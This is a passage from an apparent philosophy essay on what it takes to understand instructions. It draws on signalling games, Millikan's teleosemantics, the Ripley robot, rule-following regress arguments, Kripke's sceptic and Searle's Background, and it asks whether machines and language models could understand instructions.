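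A follower of Heidegger could insist that the officer is engaged after all. She learned about such arrows by crossing roads, she would know what to do if she stepped outside, and sitting in a café is another limiting case of being on one's way. This seems right, but it makes the requirement so easy to meet that no waking adult could fail it, and then we can't use human cases to test whether it holds.

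Wittgenstein is less open to this objection, because he doesn't treat failing to act as failing to understand. One of his examples is an absent-minded man who hears "Right turn!", turns left, clutches his forehead, says "Oh! *right* turn" and turns right. He turned the wrong way at first, but it would be strange to conclude that he didn't know what the words meant.

### Hens and thermostats

If the requirement is this easy to meet, things that understand nothing may meet it too. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is always regulating the temperature, and turning the dial to 22 changes what it does. It meets the requirement better than the robot arm in the kitchen, which does nothing between commands.

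Wittgenstein discusses a similar case. We say that a cock calls the hens by crowing, but he suspects that we are borrowing this description from human language. The crowing looks quite different if we imagine it physically causing the hens to move. Yet he also asks whether "Come to me" would stop being a sentence if someone showed how it makes a hearer's leg muscles contract. Presumably it wouldn't, so showing that a sign works by physical causes doesn't prove that its hearer fails to understand it.

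A more useful distinction is between the effect of words and what they order. Wittgenstein points out that "Milk me sugar" may make a hearer stare and gape, but that doesn't make it an order to stare and gape, even if the speaker wanted exactly that effect. The absent-minded man can see for himself that what he did isn't what the words ordered. When a thermostat turns the heating on at the wrong temperature, only the householder notices the mistake. One could therefore add that a hearer must be able to recognize its own mistakes. This excludes the thermostat, but it is a new condition, and being engaged in an activity doesn't guarantee that a hearer meets it.

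A defender of the orientation requirement can accept this, because the requirement is only a necessary condition. Wittgenstein describes people who make sounds while thoroughly engaged in ordinary human activities, but he wouldn't call the sounds a language. If someone gags these people, their work falls into confusion, yet an explorer can find no regular connection between the sounds and the actions. Hertzberg objects that an explorer who doesn't know the language wouldn't know which regularities to look for. Someone who listened to Chinese without realizing that tone matters might also hear no order in it.

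Heidegger can exclude the thermostat more directly. His chains of purposes end in a person for whose sake the equipment is used. The thermostat heats the room for the sake of the people who live there, so it is equipment and has no purposes of its own. The same would be true of the robot arm. Hubert Dreyfus later drew on Heidegger to criticize artificial intelligence. But Heidegger says that these final purposes always belong to Dasein, which seems to exclude the dog as well, although a dog acts for its own sake when it looks for food. Wittgenstein's remark that an arrow points only when "a living being" applies it includes the dog and excludes both machines. He doesn't explain there why being alive should make the difference.

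## How a signal can tell someone what to do rather than what is so

Heidegger's arrow directs pedestrians who are already on their way somewhere, and Wittgenstein's arrow points only when a living being applies it. Other philosophers have tried to explain how signs direct action without the explanation mentioning life or experience. On their accounts, a sign is an instruction because of the job it does between a sender and a receiver and how it came to do that job. Such accounts could apply to hens and robots as well as people.

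### A game with two readings

In *Convention*, David Lewis (1969) imagined a sender who can see the state of the world but can't act on it, and a receiver who can act but sees only the sender's signals. Both want the receiver to do whatever suits the state. Suppose Ana can see the sky from her window, but Ben, in a basement flat, can't. Each morning she hangs out a red or a blue towel, and he leaves with or without an umbrella.

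| State | Signal | Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | Red towel | Take the umbrella |
| Dry | Blue towel | Leave the umbrella |

They could swap the colours and do just as well. The red towel can mean "it is raining" or "take the umbrella", and the table gives no reason to prefer either reading.

Ana has four ways of using the towels and Ben has four ways of responding, which makes sixteen combinations. Two get the umbrella right every day, two get it wrong every day, and the other twelve get it right half the time if it rains on half the days. Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems.

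*Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* points out that Lewis assumed the players were rational and already had thoughts. Later versions drop this assumption. In one, described in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025), Ana would have an urn for rain and an urn for dry weather, each holding a red ball and a blue ball. She draws a ball from the urn for that day's weather, hangs out the matching towel and puts the ball back. Ben has an urn for each colour of towel, with a ball for each act. He draws a ball from the urn for the towel he sees, does the matching act and puts the ball back. Whenever he does the right thing, each of them adds another ball of the kind they drew to the urn it came from. Successful choices become more likely, so the towels can acquire a steady use even if neither player understood anything at the start.

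### Who does the thinking

Lewis separated the two readings by asking who has to deliberate. If Ana just passes on what she sees and Ben decides what to do, the towel is a "signal-that". If Ana decides what Ben should do and he simply does it, the towel is a "signal-to". If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral.

Simon Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, built this idea into the game. He counts any processing of information that leads to an output as deliberation, so even a cell could deliberate. In one state, the players score only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, and in the other, only if the receiver deliberates. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes give the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close and the ground call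 for a hawk that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the hawk call works as an imperative, because a squirrel that stops to think may die, and the ground call as an indicative, because there is time to look around.

In his simulations, populations of senders and receivers always developed working signals, with the right party deliberating. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring gave no credit for any other division of labour. When he gave half marks for some of the wrong divisions, about 80% of the populations still reached the best arrangement, and in the rest one side did all the deliberating.

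Deliberation seems a poor test for sentences, however. A friend's instruction to be in Turin by noon may require hard thought about trains, while "the pan is on fire" requires very little. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, argues that models should use linguists' criteria for distinguishing clause types. Linguists doing fieldwork don't identify imperatives by checking who deliberated. Chen notes that this objection has less force against an account of squirrels.

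### Measuring what a signal carries

The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected that each of Huttegger's signals still fixes both the state and the act. He thought an indicative should fix only the state, and an imperative only the act. According to Chen, Zollman showed how this could happen with one sender and two receivers who have to do different things.

Suppose a café manager wants Carla on the terrace and Dan at the bar on cold days, and the reverse on hot days. She could text "cold" to both. Both would learn what the weather is, but the same word would send Carla outside and keep Dan in. Or she could text "out" to one and "in" to the other. Each would then know what to do, but someone who saw only the word "out" couldn't tell whether the day was hot or cold.

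The difference can be measured in bits. When a signal makes something certain, the information it carries about that thing is

log₂ (probability after the signal ÷ probability before it)

so a signal that doubles a probability carries one bit. Suppose rain, snow and sun are equally likely, and Ana has a towel for each. Ben takes his umbrella in rain or snow and leaves it behind in sun. The white towel, for snow, raises the probability of snow from 1/3 to 1, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It raises the probability that Ben takes his umbrella from 2/3 to 1, which is log₂ 1.5, or only 0.58 bits. By this measure the white towel is mainly a report.

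The yellow towel, for sun, carries 1.58 bits about the weather and 1.58 about what Ben does, because he leaves his umbrella behind on only a third of days. Averaged over the three towels, the figures are 1.58 bits about the weather and 0.92 about what Ben does. Using the average avoids classing the yellow towel as neutral and the white one as a report, which would be strange since Ana uses them in the same way.

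Now suppose Ana and Ben want to meet and don't care where. Ana picks the station, the park or the café at random and hangs out the towel that stands for it. The towel looks like a pure instruction. It carries 0 bits about the state of the world, because nothing in the world affected her choice, but 1.58 bits about Ben's act, because it raises the probability that he goes to the café, say, from 1/3 to 1.

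The towel carries zero bits about the state of the world only if that state leaves out Ana's own choice. If her choice is included, the towel carries 1.58 bits about both the state of the world and what Ben does, and it could be a report of where she is going. *The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) uses a similar measure to argue that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are commands to get more or less of something. It counts only the world outside the mind, as it affects the senses. That restriction is reasonable for a creature's own feelings, but it doesn't justify leaving out Ana's choice, which is outside Ben's mind. The paper also treats the measure as fallible evidence of what a mental state means, not as a definition.

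Another difficulty is that the signals in Huttegger's and Zollman's games have no parts, whereas "the door is shut" and "shut the door" have the same content and mark their difference in force. Chen gives the sender two-part messages. One part reports a fact, and the other shows whether the receiver can act on that fact alone or must also check something that only he can see. Chen reads "enough to act on" as an imperative marker and "check first" as an indicative one. In his simulations, players could learn such a system by reinforcement. The two parts had separate jobs in about a third of the arrangements that always worked. In the rest, the parts made sense only in combination. Chen concedes that the marker might be reporting another fact about the world, and his game gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

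Disobedience is a problem for any measure of this kind. If a class is just as noisy after the teacher shouts "quiet!" as before, the shout carries no information about what the pupils do, but it is still an order.

### What keeps a sign in use

Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) can explain why the teacher's shout is an order, because its account depends on a sign's history. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind keeps being reproduced. They needn't have done it often. The blink reflex, for example, may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Likewise, speakers keep using imperatives because hearers carry them out often enough, and hearers keep responding because doing so benefits them often enough. Because its function comes from this history, "Quiet!" has the function of producing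 quiet even in a classroom where it never works.

For Millikan, a sign is directive if its function is to guide whoever uses it to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if something must be true for the user's response to succeed in the normal way. Her main example is a hen calling her chicks to food. Evolution has kept the call because it brings chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. Coming does them good only if there is food, so the call also describes food as being there. She calls signs that are both directive and descriptive pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

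Millikan thinks the hen's food call leads a chick straight to action. The call isn't a report and an order joined together. A chick that used separate reports and orders would have to form a belief that there is food, combine it with a desire to eat and infer what to do. Millikan thinks signs like the call are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, and she finds them in human language too. An officer who says "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" directly gives the soldier both an intention and an expectation about where he will be at six.

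Millikan reverses the usual account of force and content. In Searle's F(p), a speaker can combine the same content, p, with different forces, F. Millikan derives the content from the sign's function, so a sign has no content until it has a force, and one sign can have two contents.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that on this view every representation must be both directive and descriptive. To count as a representation, a sign must be meant to lead its receiver to do something, which gives it directive content, and the success of that response must depend on something being the case, which gives it descriptive content. So Millikan can't explain how pure orders arose from double signs, even though the promise of such an explanation was a main reason for believing in them. One reply is that only signs closely tied to particular responses are directive.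 That might rescue pure descriptions, but it doesn't help with "close the door", which is tied to a particular response and so would still be both.

Millikan could accept that orders describe something too. "Close the door" works only if the door is open, so a hearer who can't see the door can learn from the order that it is probably open. Even Ana's towel for the café works only if she goes there herself. But if these conditions count as descriptive content, the account no longer separates telling someone what to do from telling them what is so. It would need a further test, such as whether the receiver's response depends mainly on what the signal describes or on what it directs.

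### A robot with two memories

*A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning* (Roy, 2007) describes Ripley, a robot designed to handle statements and instructions differently. Ripley is an arm fixed to a table, with cameras on its gripper, and it talks with a person sitting opposite. One memory holds its picture of the current situation, which statements change. Another holds its drives, which instructions change. These drives are curiosity, keeping its motors cool and doing as it is told. The control program selects a drive, compares the situation that would satisfy it with the actual one, and plans actions to remove the difference.

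In Roy's example, the person tells Ripley that there is a red cup on the left. Ripley can't see the cup, but it records one there and says "OK". When the person asks how big the cup is, Ripley can't say. The person tells it to look left, and it then answers that the cup is small. When told to pick the cup up, Ripley tries three times, fails because the cup is slippery, records the failure and says "sorry". The instruction changed the right memory and produced the right plan, so Ripley failed for lack of ability.

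Ripley's concept of a cup is made up of actions the robot can perform. Recording a cup at some place means predicting that looking and grasping there will succeed. Ripley therefore fits the repertoire requirement, but only because Roy built its concepts out of actions, and one working design can't show that every hearer needs concepts of that kind. Roy also holds that an interpreter of language must have goals of its own, which is close to the orientation requirement. Ripley has a drive to rest because earlier versions burned out their motors. It is debatable whether keeping the motors cool is therefore Ripley's own goal or only a goal of the people who had to replace them.

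### Whether training counts as selection

No engineer decides which internal activity in a trained network should respond to statements and which to instructions, so a functional account has to be based on what training did and whether it was a kind of selection. The standard definition of function, as Artiga gives it, requires only that "some process" selected earlier items of the same kind for their effects. In biology that process is usually natural selection, but Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's theory can also assign functions to the products of selection within a single lifetime.

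Learning by trial and reward fits this well. In the urn game, each success adds a ball, so a choice that worked becomes more likely to be made again. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of software agents by reward alone. Each agent saw only its own state but needed to know its partner's to do the task. The agents started without a language and learned to send signals that mainly conveyed the sender's state. Those signals, like the hen's call, are in use because responding to them led to success.

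Developers mostly train language models and robot policies by slightly adjusting all of a network's parameters to reduce its error on each batch of examples. This process doesn't copy successful variants or eliminate rivals, so someone who takes Millikan's talk of reproduction strictly could deny that it is selection. But the parameters end up as they are because of their effects on the error, and that seems to be the part of selection that matters for functions.

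If training does count, a language model's functions depend on what its developers trained it to do. Training on text keeps whatever helps the model predict the next words, so the function of its response to a request is to predict what people write after requests. Instruction tuning keeps whatever leads to a good response, so only a tuned model plausibly has internal states whose function is to get the request carried out. Critics who call a language model's output meaningless would have to explain why functions of this kind aren't enough for meaning. The words "put the red cup on the shelf" are directive in either case, because their function comes from their history among people.

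The account also implies that a thermostat contains a directive. Manufacturers keep making thermostats because turning the dial to 22 tends to bring the room to 22 degrees, so the dial setting has the function of guiding the heating to that result. Roy uses the thermostat as his simplest example of a goal-driven system. A defender of the account can accept this implication, since the directive is a very simple one. Millikan says that only a more advanced system can store information that has no immediate use or represent a goal that it doesn't yet know how to reach. Ripley does the first when it remembers a cup it hasn't seen, but a thermostat does neither.

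### Function and understanding

Even if function determines what a signal does, it may not determine what the receiver understands. A chick that runs to the food has responded as the call was selected to make it respond, but it may not know that its mother wants it to come. Conversely, someone who refuses an order understands it, even though the order fails to perform its function. Pierre Jacob thinks Millikan's theory explains well why linguistic signs survive but must be supplemented with an account of the psychology of speakers and hearers.

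Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that functions give a signal any content that could be true or false. Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin overlook the difference between things that merely vary together and a mapping that a system has the function of using. Smoke varies with fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error. A honeybee's dance also varies with the direction and distance of nectar, but other bees use it to find the nectar, so a dance that sends them to an empty field is wrong. This answers Hutto and Myin's objection, but a bee could follow a correct dance without understanding anything.

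Millikan replies in part that there may be no single inner state that the chick lacks. As *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* explains, she denies that all competent users of a word must share a psychological state. In her view, they share a public practice and the things the word is about. There is still an obvious difference between the chick and the person who refuses an order.

A better reply describes that difference in functional terms too. The person who refuses can represent what the speaker wants without acting on it, weigh it against his other goals and recognize whether somebody else has done it. The chick can probably do none of these. On this reply, a receiver that only responds to directives doesn't yet understand them. Understanding requires further abilities, whose functions evolution, learning or training could in principle supply. Someone who thinks understanding also requires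 lived experience would need to say what experience adds to these abilities.

None of this requires each hearer to have the skill to do what the speaker asks. Imperatives stay in use because enough people carry them out, and the paralysed woman can learn what "put" means from that practice without carrying them out herself.

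## The regress argument that rules cannot be followed by rules alone

Lewis Carroll, Gilbert Ryle and Wittgenstein each gave a version of a well-known argument that written rules can never fully replace practical ability. The argument would rule out one way of extending the example of the paralysed woman. If she can understand "put" without putting anything anywhere, perhaps a hearer with no practical ability at all could understand instructions by relying on a dictionary for the words, a manual for each task and another book on how to use the manuals.

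### The Tortoise, the chess player and the pupil

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But he won't yet accept what follows from them:

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

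Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles offers (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too. Months later they have written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

The Tortoise has all the information he needs, but he never draws the conclusion. Logicians therefore separate premises from rules of inference, which permit a move from some lines of a proof to another line. A system of logic can do without starting assumptions, but it needs at least one rule of inference, and adding the rule as a premise does not replace the rule itself.

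Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used Carroll's puzzle against the view that people act intelligently only by first considering a proposition about how to act. He imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and maxim he can think of. The bad player memorizes them all but still plays badly. He may not see which maxim fits the position, or may not know how to apply it. Considering a maxim is itself something people can do well or badly, so if doing it well required considering another maxim first, nobody could ever begin.

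Ryle also asks what could connect considering a maxim with moving a chess piece. On the view he attacks, one part of the mind considers propositions and another part acts. A go-between connecting the two parts would have to do both, so by the same reasoning it would need a part that considers, a part that acts and a go-between of its own.

In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He may have understood the instruction as the teacher would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can give him another rule, but he can interpret that one strangely too, just as a walker can misinterpret a signpost. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox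 that a rule can't determine what to do, because any action can be made to fit the rule on some interpretation.

In *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, Waights Hickman says Wittgenstein considers several things that might connect a rule with the next number in a series, including a further rule, an intuition, and a specific proposition such as "after 1008, 1010". They all fail because someone who could doubt how to apply the original rule could also doubt how to apply whatever was added to it. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it.

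### The argument in steps

Carroll and Ryle ask how anyone gets from a rule to an act. Wittgenstein also asks what makes one act the right one. Applied to instructions, their arguments have a common core:

1. To follow an instruction, a hearer must apply it to her situation, and she can do this correctly or incorrectly.
2. Suppose that she could apply an instruction correctly only by following a further instruction about how to apply it.
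3. Then she would have to follow infinitely many instructions before she could follow the first.
4. Nobody can do that, but people do follow instructions.
5. So people apply some instructions correctly without following further ones.
6. Doing this exercises an ability that doesn't consist in following instructions.
7. So some ability must come before any instruction can be followed.

The first premise is clearly true of words on paper, since a recipe can go unused forever, but it is less clearly true of knowledge. Waights Hickman argues that knowing a rule and being able to apply it aren't separate achievements. Without the ability to apply "add 2", the pupil has only a formula in his head. Ryle makes a similar point about facts. He says that a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley no longer really knows it if he can't use it to work out any other distance or to correct a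 false estimate. Still, a hearer receives words from a speaker, so the premise is true in the case the argument depends on.

The third step would fail if an instruction could cover its own use. But adding "apply every instruction sensibly, including this one" to the library would not help, because the bad chess player could memorize that too and apply it as badly as the rest. Nor could a hearer get through infinitely many instructions by going faster and faster. Carroll's Achilles could finish a race of infinitely many distances because they kept getting shorter, but the Tortoise warns him that in the logical race each distance is longer than the one before.

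The regress argument concludes that some ability must come before any instruction. It shows only that following each instruction takes some ability, possibly a different one each time, not that one basic stock of abilities lies behind all instructions. Nor does the ability have to come earlier in time. A child might learn to count and learn to follow "count to five" together, as long as her counting doesn't consist entirely in following other instructions.

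### Whether the ability is knowledge of facts

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) defend intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. They argue that using knowledge doesn't require a separate act of consulting it, so their view doesn't lead to a regress. For instance, a woman leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the handle opens the door, but she doesn't have to say this to herself first.

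This answers Ryle if his argument is about acts of contemplation. Waights Hickman thinks it misses his main point, which is that propositions don't apply themselves, whether or not anyone contemplates them. But she defends intellectualism too. In her view, the regress refutes a picture of knowledge as sentences stored in the mind, for ordinary facts as well as for know-how. A cook who had only stored the sentence "the pan is hot" would still need to know when to retrieve it and what to do about it. So the regress doesn't show that know-how and knowledge of facts are different kinds of knowledge.

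The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects to recasting the dispute in terms of inner states or representations, because this begs the question against Ryle. The dispute matters little for instructions, though, because a speaker can't supply the ability just by adding more sentences, whether or not it counts as knowledge of facts.

Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, defends a middle position inspired by Ryle. He argues that knowing how to do something requires the ability to do it, an understanding of what doing it takes, and knowledge of facts about it, all working together. This explains what is wrong with the bad chess player, who knows the maxims but can't play by them, and why a lucky beginner who wins a game doesn't yet know how to play.

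Löwenstein's view is harder to apply to people who have lost an ability. Waights Hickman mentions a piano teacher with arthritis who can no longer play but still seems to know how. Löwenstein would have to deny that she knows how, or say that she still has the ability in a sense that allows for her stiff fingers. But his view doesn't imply that she fails to understand the instruction "play a scale", because he treats understanding as only one ingredient of know-how, which someone could have without knowing how.

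### Fodor's little man

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, imagines a little man who lives in a person's head with a library. When the person wants to tie her shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*. He reads an instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and presses a button with the same words on it. Wheels, levers and hydraulics then make her hand grip the lace. He continues until he reads the word "end", then puts the book back.

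The obvious objection is that the little man would need a smaller man in his own head to explain how he reads. Fodor replies that the little man is only a temporary stand-in for mental faculties that psychologists can't yet describe. The explanation lies in the list of steps, and to complete the explanation, psychologists would have to break the steps down until nobody needed to read them.

Fodor calls the smallest steps elementary operations. According to *A Theory of Practical Meaning* (Pavese 2017), an operation is elementary for a system if the system can perform it but can't perform only part of it. The system doesn't perform it by doing other things first. If everything the brain does is a sequence of such operations, the regress of little men ends.

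Fodor accepts part of Ryle's argument. The little man's library contains a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin well, because "well" describes how he performs rather than a further act he has to look up. If speaking Latin well needed its own instructions, following those well would need more, and so on.

### One program, all the way down

Suppose a machine can store a number, add two numbers, subtract 1 and check whether a number is 0, but has no operation for multiplying. The following program, adapted from one of Pavese's examples, multiplies n by m:

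1. Set the result to 0.
2. If m is 0, stop.
3. Add n to the result.
4. Subtract 1 from m.
5. Go back to line 2.

If n is 4 and m is 3, the machine goes through these stages:

| Stage | Result | m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 3 |
| After one round | 4 | 2 |
| After two rounds | 8 | 1 |
| After three rounds | 12 | 0 |

It then finds that m is 0 and stops, with the result 12. "Multiply 4 by 3" has become three additions, along with some storing, subtracting and checking.

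Someone could ask how the machine adds. In binary, 4 is 100, so in the second round the machine has to add 100 and 100. A circuit goes through the columns from right to left. In the third column it finds two 1s, writes 0 and carries 1, which gives 1000, or 8. It detects the two 1s with a gate whose output wire has a high voltage only when both of its input wires do. Engineers have arranged these parts so that their physical behaviour matches the arithmetic, and there are no further instructions at this level for the gate to look up.

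The machine also has to get from one line to the next. Pavese points out that a system might be able to perform A and perform B without being able to perform one after the other. If it needed an instruction for combining them, the regress would start again. So she adds basic ways of combining operations, such as performing them in order or performing one only if a condition holds. The Tortoise lacks a similar ability, since he has every line of the proof but can't move from one to the next.

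Which operations are elementary depends on the system and can change. Multiplying might be elementary for another machine that has a circuit for it. Pavese cites research on "chunking", in which practice turns a sequence of movements into a single unit. A beginner may tie a knot in six steps that a sailor performs as one.

### Practical meaning and ordinary instructions

Pavese uses elementary operations to explain what it is to represent a task in a practical way. When someone intends to pour wine, her brain has to turn the intention into motor commands. Her hand could take infinitely many paths, and she could follow each of them with different joint angles and muscle movements. A command that specified only the task would not determine which path or movements to use, so Pavese argues that the command must also specify a method, which breaks the task down into operations that are elementary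 for that particular motor system. She calls this method the command's practical meaning.

In earlier work, Pavese argued that nobody can understand a practical meaning, in the relevant sense, without being able to do the task. This sounds like the specific-skill requirement. One objection is that programmers understand instructions for computers without being able to do everything the computers do. Her first reply is that the programmers understand the meaning, but not practically. Her second is that they grasp a different meaning, because their elementary operations differ from the computer's.

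Both replies may work for motor commands, but they don't extend to what people say to each other. Pavese herself notes that the English imperative "Dance!" leaves the method open, so a hearer can comply with a tango or a salsa. When Ana asks Ben to take the soup off the stove, his motor system needs a method, but her sentence doesn't specify one. The paralysed woman can understand the sentence without a motor command for lifting a pan.

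Robert Brandom, in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), describes how simple abilities can combine into complex ones. Someone who can multiply and subtract already has the abilities she needs for long division, if she can also use them in the right order and let each result determine the next step. Brandom calls this algorithmic elaboration. It explains why simple abilities are so useful, since a pupil who has them can follow a page of instructions and do something she has never done before.

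Some abilities cannot be built up this way. Brandom contrasts algorithms with training, in which a pupil gets from one ability to another through practice and correction, though nobody can write down the steps. Most people learn to ride a bicycle like this. Even where an algorithm exists, a hearer can understand the task without knowing the algorithm. Suppose someone asks a pupil to divide 391 by 17 before she has learned long division. She may not know how to find the answer, but if a friend suggests 23, she can confirm it by multiplying. Her ability to multiply helps her understand the request, but she understands it before she can combine her abilities to carry it out.

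### Whether mechanism gives understanding

Fodor later compared the mind to a computer with two languages. Programmers write in one, and the computer translates it into the other, a machine language that engineers have built it to use. He thought people understand English in the same way, by translating it into an innate language of thought. This seems to raise the question of how they understand the language of thought. The standard reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is that people think in this language but don't interpret it, so they need no further language to understand it.

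Tanney (2009), in *Ryle’s Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, asks why the explanation couldn't stop one level earlier, with English. Perhaps people learn to use "chair" through training and a natural capacity to notice similarities. Fodor answered that English needs an explanation because people learn it, whereas the inner language is innate. Tanney objects that this assumes what he has to prove, that learning English requires an inner language. The objection seems right, because Fodor's mechanism shows that inner instructions needn't lead to a regress, but not that people have any.

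Tanney also argues that the mechanism only produces behaviour that fits a rule. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but they don't follow them. Fodor thought computers differ from planets because a representation of the rule is among the causes of what a computer does. Daniel Dennett similarly said that a computer's command to dig "goes straight to the shovel", with nobody in between to understand and obey it. For Tanney, this is why the computer isn't following a rule. A person who follows a recipe can misread it or apply it wrongly, as Tanney did as a child when she put a cup of milk into biscuit dough instead of a tablespoon. If engineers have built a machine so that its states cause the right operations, it can break down, but it can't misunderstand. She concludes that the designer follows the rule, and the machine only behaves in accordance with it.

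This may not show a lack of understanding. Tanney reserves "following a rule" for people who consult a statement of it. By that standard, Ryle's good chess player usually isn't following rules either, but only playing in accordance with them. Tanney accepts that acting in accordance with a rule is sometimes enough for acting intelligently. So a machine that doesn't consult its rules could still be intelligent, and only some other test could show that it isn't.

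Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces intelligence. A circus seal can learn complicated tricks by drill. A recruit who is trained to shoot or read a map also learns to recognize mistakes and to avoid or correct them. A machine that multiplies by following a program is like the seal, since it would carry out a program with a wrong line in it just as readily. But this limitation belongs to that particular program. The regress argument doesn't show that a mechanism couldn't detect and correct its own mistakes, and if people's brains work by elementary operations, some mechanisms do.

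Tanney could reply that an engineer still decides what counts as a mistake for the machine. But children also get their first standards from other people. A pupil who has learned to multiply can eventually use the standards her teacher taught her to catch the teacher in an error. If a machine could catch its designer's errors in the same way, it would be hard to maintain that only the designer was following the rule.

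### Kripke's sceptic

So far the argument has assumed that there is a right way to continue following a rule. Saul Kripke questioned this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Carla has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" to mean "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as plus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

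Carla might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, and the regress of rules begins again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means. This is a stronger claim than that nobody can find out what she meant. Kripke didn't claim that Wittgenstein would have approved of every part of this argument.

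Kripke, in a response he attributes to Wittgenstein, accepts that there is no such fact and explains what people are doing when they say that someone means plus. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she gives an answer like 5. This describes fairly well how adults teach children. But an answer can't be correct simply because the community gives it. A whole community can make the same mistake, and it has also given only finitely many answers, so the sceptic can ask whether everyone meant quus.

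The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes two main ways of resisting the sceptic. One is dispositionalism, which says that Carla meant plus because she was already disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and that people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, so what Carla would say isn't always what she should say. A dispositionalist can restrict the account to what she would say under ideal conditions, but it is hard to specify those conditions without assuming that they are the ones in which she adds correctly.

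The same problem arises for machines. Suppose a simple computer stores numbers only up to 255 and starts again from 0 after that. If someone tells it to add 200 and 100, it gives 44. It may be adding wrongly, or it may be correctly performing a different operation, in which the numbers go round like hours on a clock. Its circuits are the same on either description. To decide between the two descriptions, people look at what its designers wanted it to do, which supports Tanney's view of such machines.

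Millikan's notion of function offers dispositionalists a better reply, because a mechanism can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform. Carla's past successes are best explained by her answers being sums, even if, as the sceptic will say, those successes fit quus too. The special clause about numbers from 57 upwards has never helped explain why her way of answering worked. This reply depends on some explanations being better than others even when they fit the same cases, which a determined sceptic may not grant.

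Non-reductionists resist the sceptic by saying that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which nobody should expect to explain in other terms. This fits Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation. However, this view doesn't help anyone decide whether a machine has grasped a rule. Researchers can test whether a language model keeps applying a rule correctly to new cases, but the sceptic could raise his question after any number of tests.

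None of these replies depends on the hearer having a practical skill. If Carla can't hold a pencil, the question of what she means by "plus" is no harder or easier to answer.

### What kind of ability stops the regress

The regress argument does not support the specific-skill requirement. The coach with ruined knees can apply "do a somersault" by telling a gymnast what went wrong in an attempt, without needing an endless series of further instructions.

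The repertoire requirement is a claim about understanding instructions, but the case for it is stronger when it is applied to carrying them out. Whoever carries out an instruction has to get from the words to things she can simply do, and has to be able to combine them. Understanding is different. The pupil who could check the answer to a division before she could find it understood the question because she could multiply. The paralysed woman shows that she understands a request when she corrects her helper. Both use abilities that don't consist in following further instructions, but these abilities don't have to be parts of the task. The regress argument doesn't require them to be practised either, because an innate ability would stop the regress just as well.

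The regress argument doesn't support the orientation requirement either, because the multiplying machine stops the regress without having any purposes of its own. Someone might add that the machine doesn't understand multiplication because it lacks purposes, but that would take a different argument.

The regress shows that a hearer must be able to respond correctly to some words without using more words to work out how. This doesn't obviously exclude a language model. Its hardware performs the arithmetic that turns a request into a reply, and the model doesn't have to read an instruction for each step. These operations stop the regress, so if the model doesn't understand the request, the reason must lie in which abilities it has. The bad chess player can also stop the regress, since he can recite a maxim when asked without needing a rule for reciting, but he still can't see how to apply it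 to his bishop.

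## What instructions leave unsaid

Speakers leave most of what they want unsaid, so someone who knows only what the words mean has the same trouble with ordinary instructions as the bad chess player has with maxims. Searle uses the term "the Background" for the abilities, habits and shared ways of doing things that hearers bring to a sentence and that give it a definite meaning.

### Cutting grass and cutting cake

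If someone hears "cut the grass" and stabs the lawn with a knife, he hasn't done what the speaker asked. Nor has someone who hears "cut the cake" and runs it over with a lawnmower. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, quotes this example from Searle, who says that "cut" has the same meaning in both orders, but hearers know that people do different things to lawns and to cakes.

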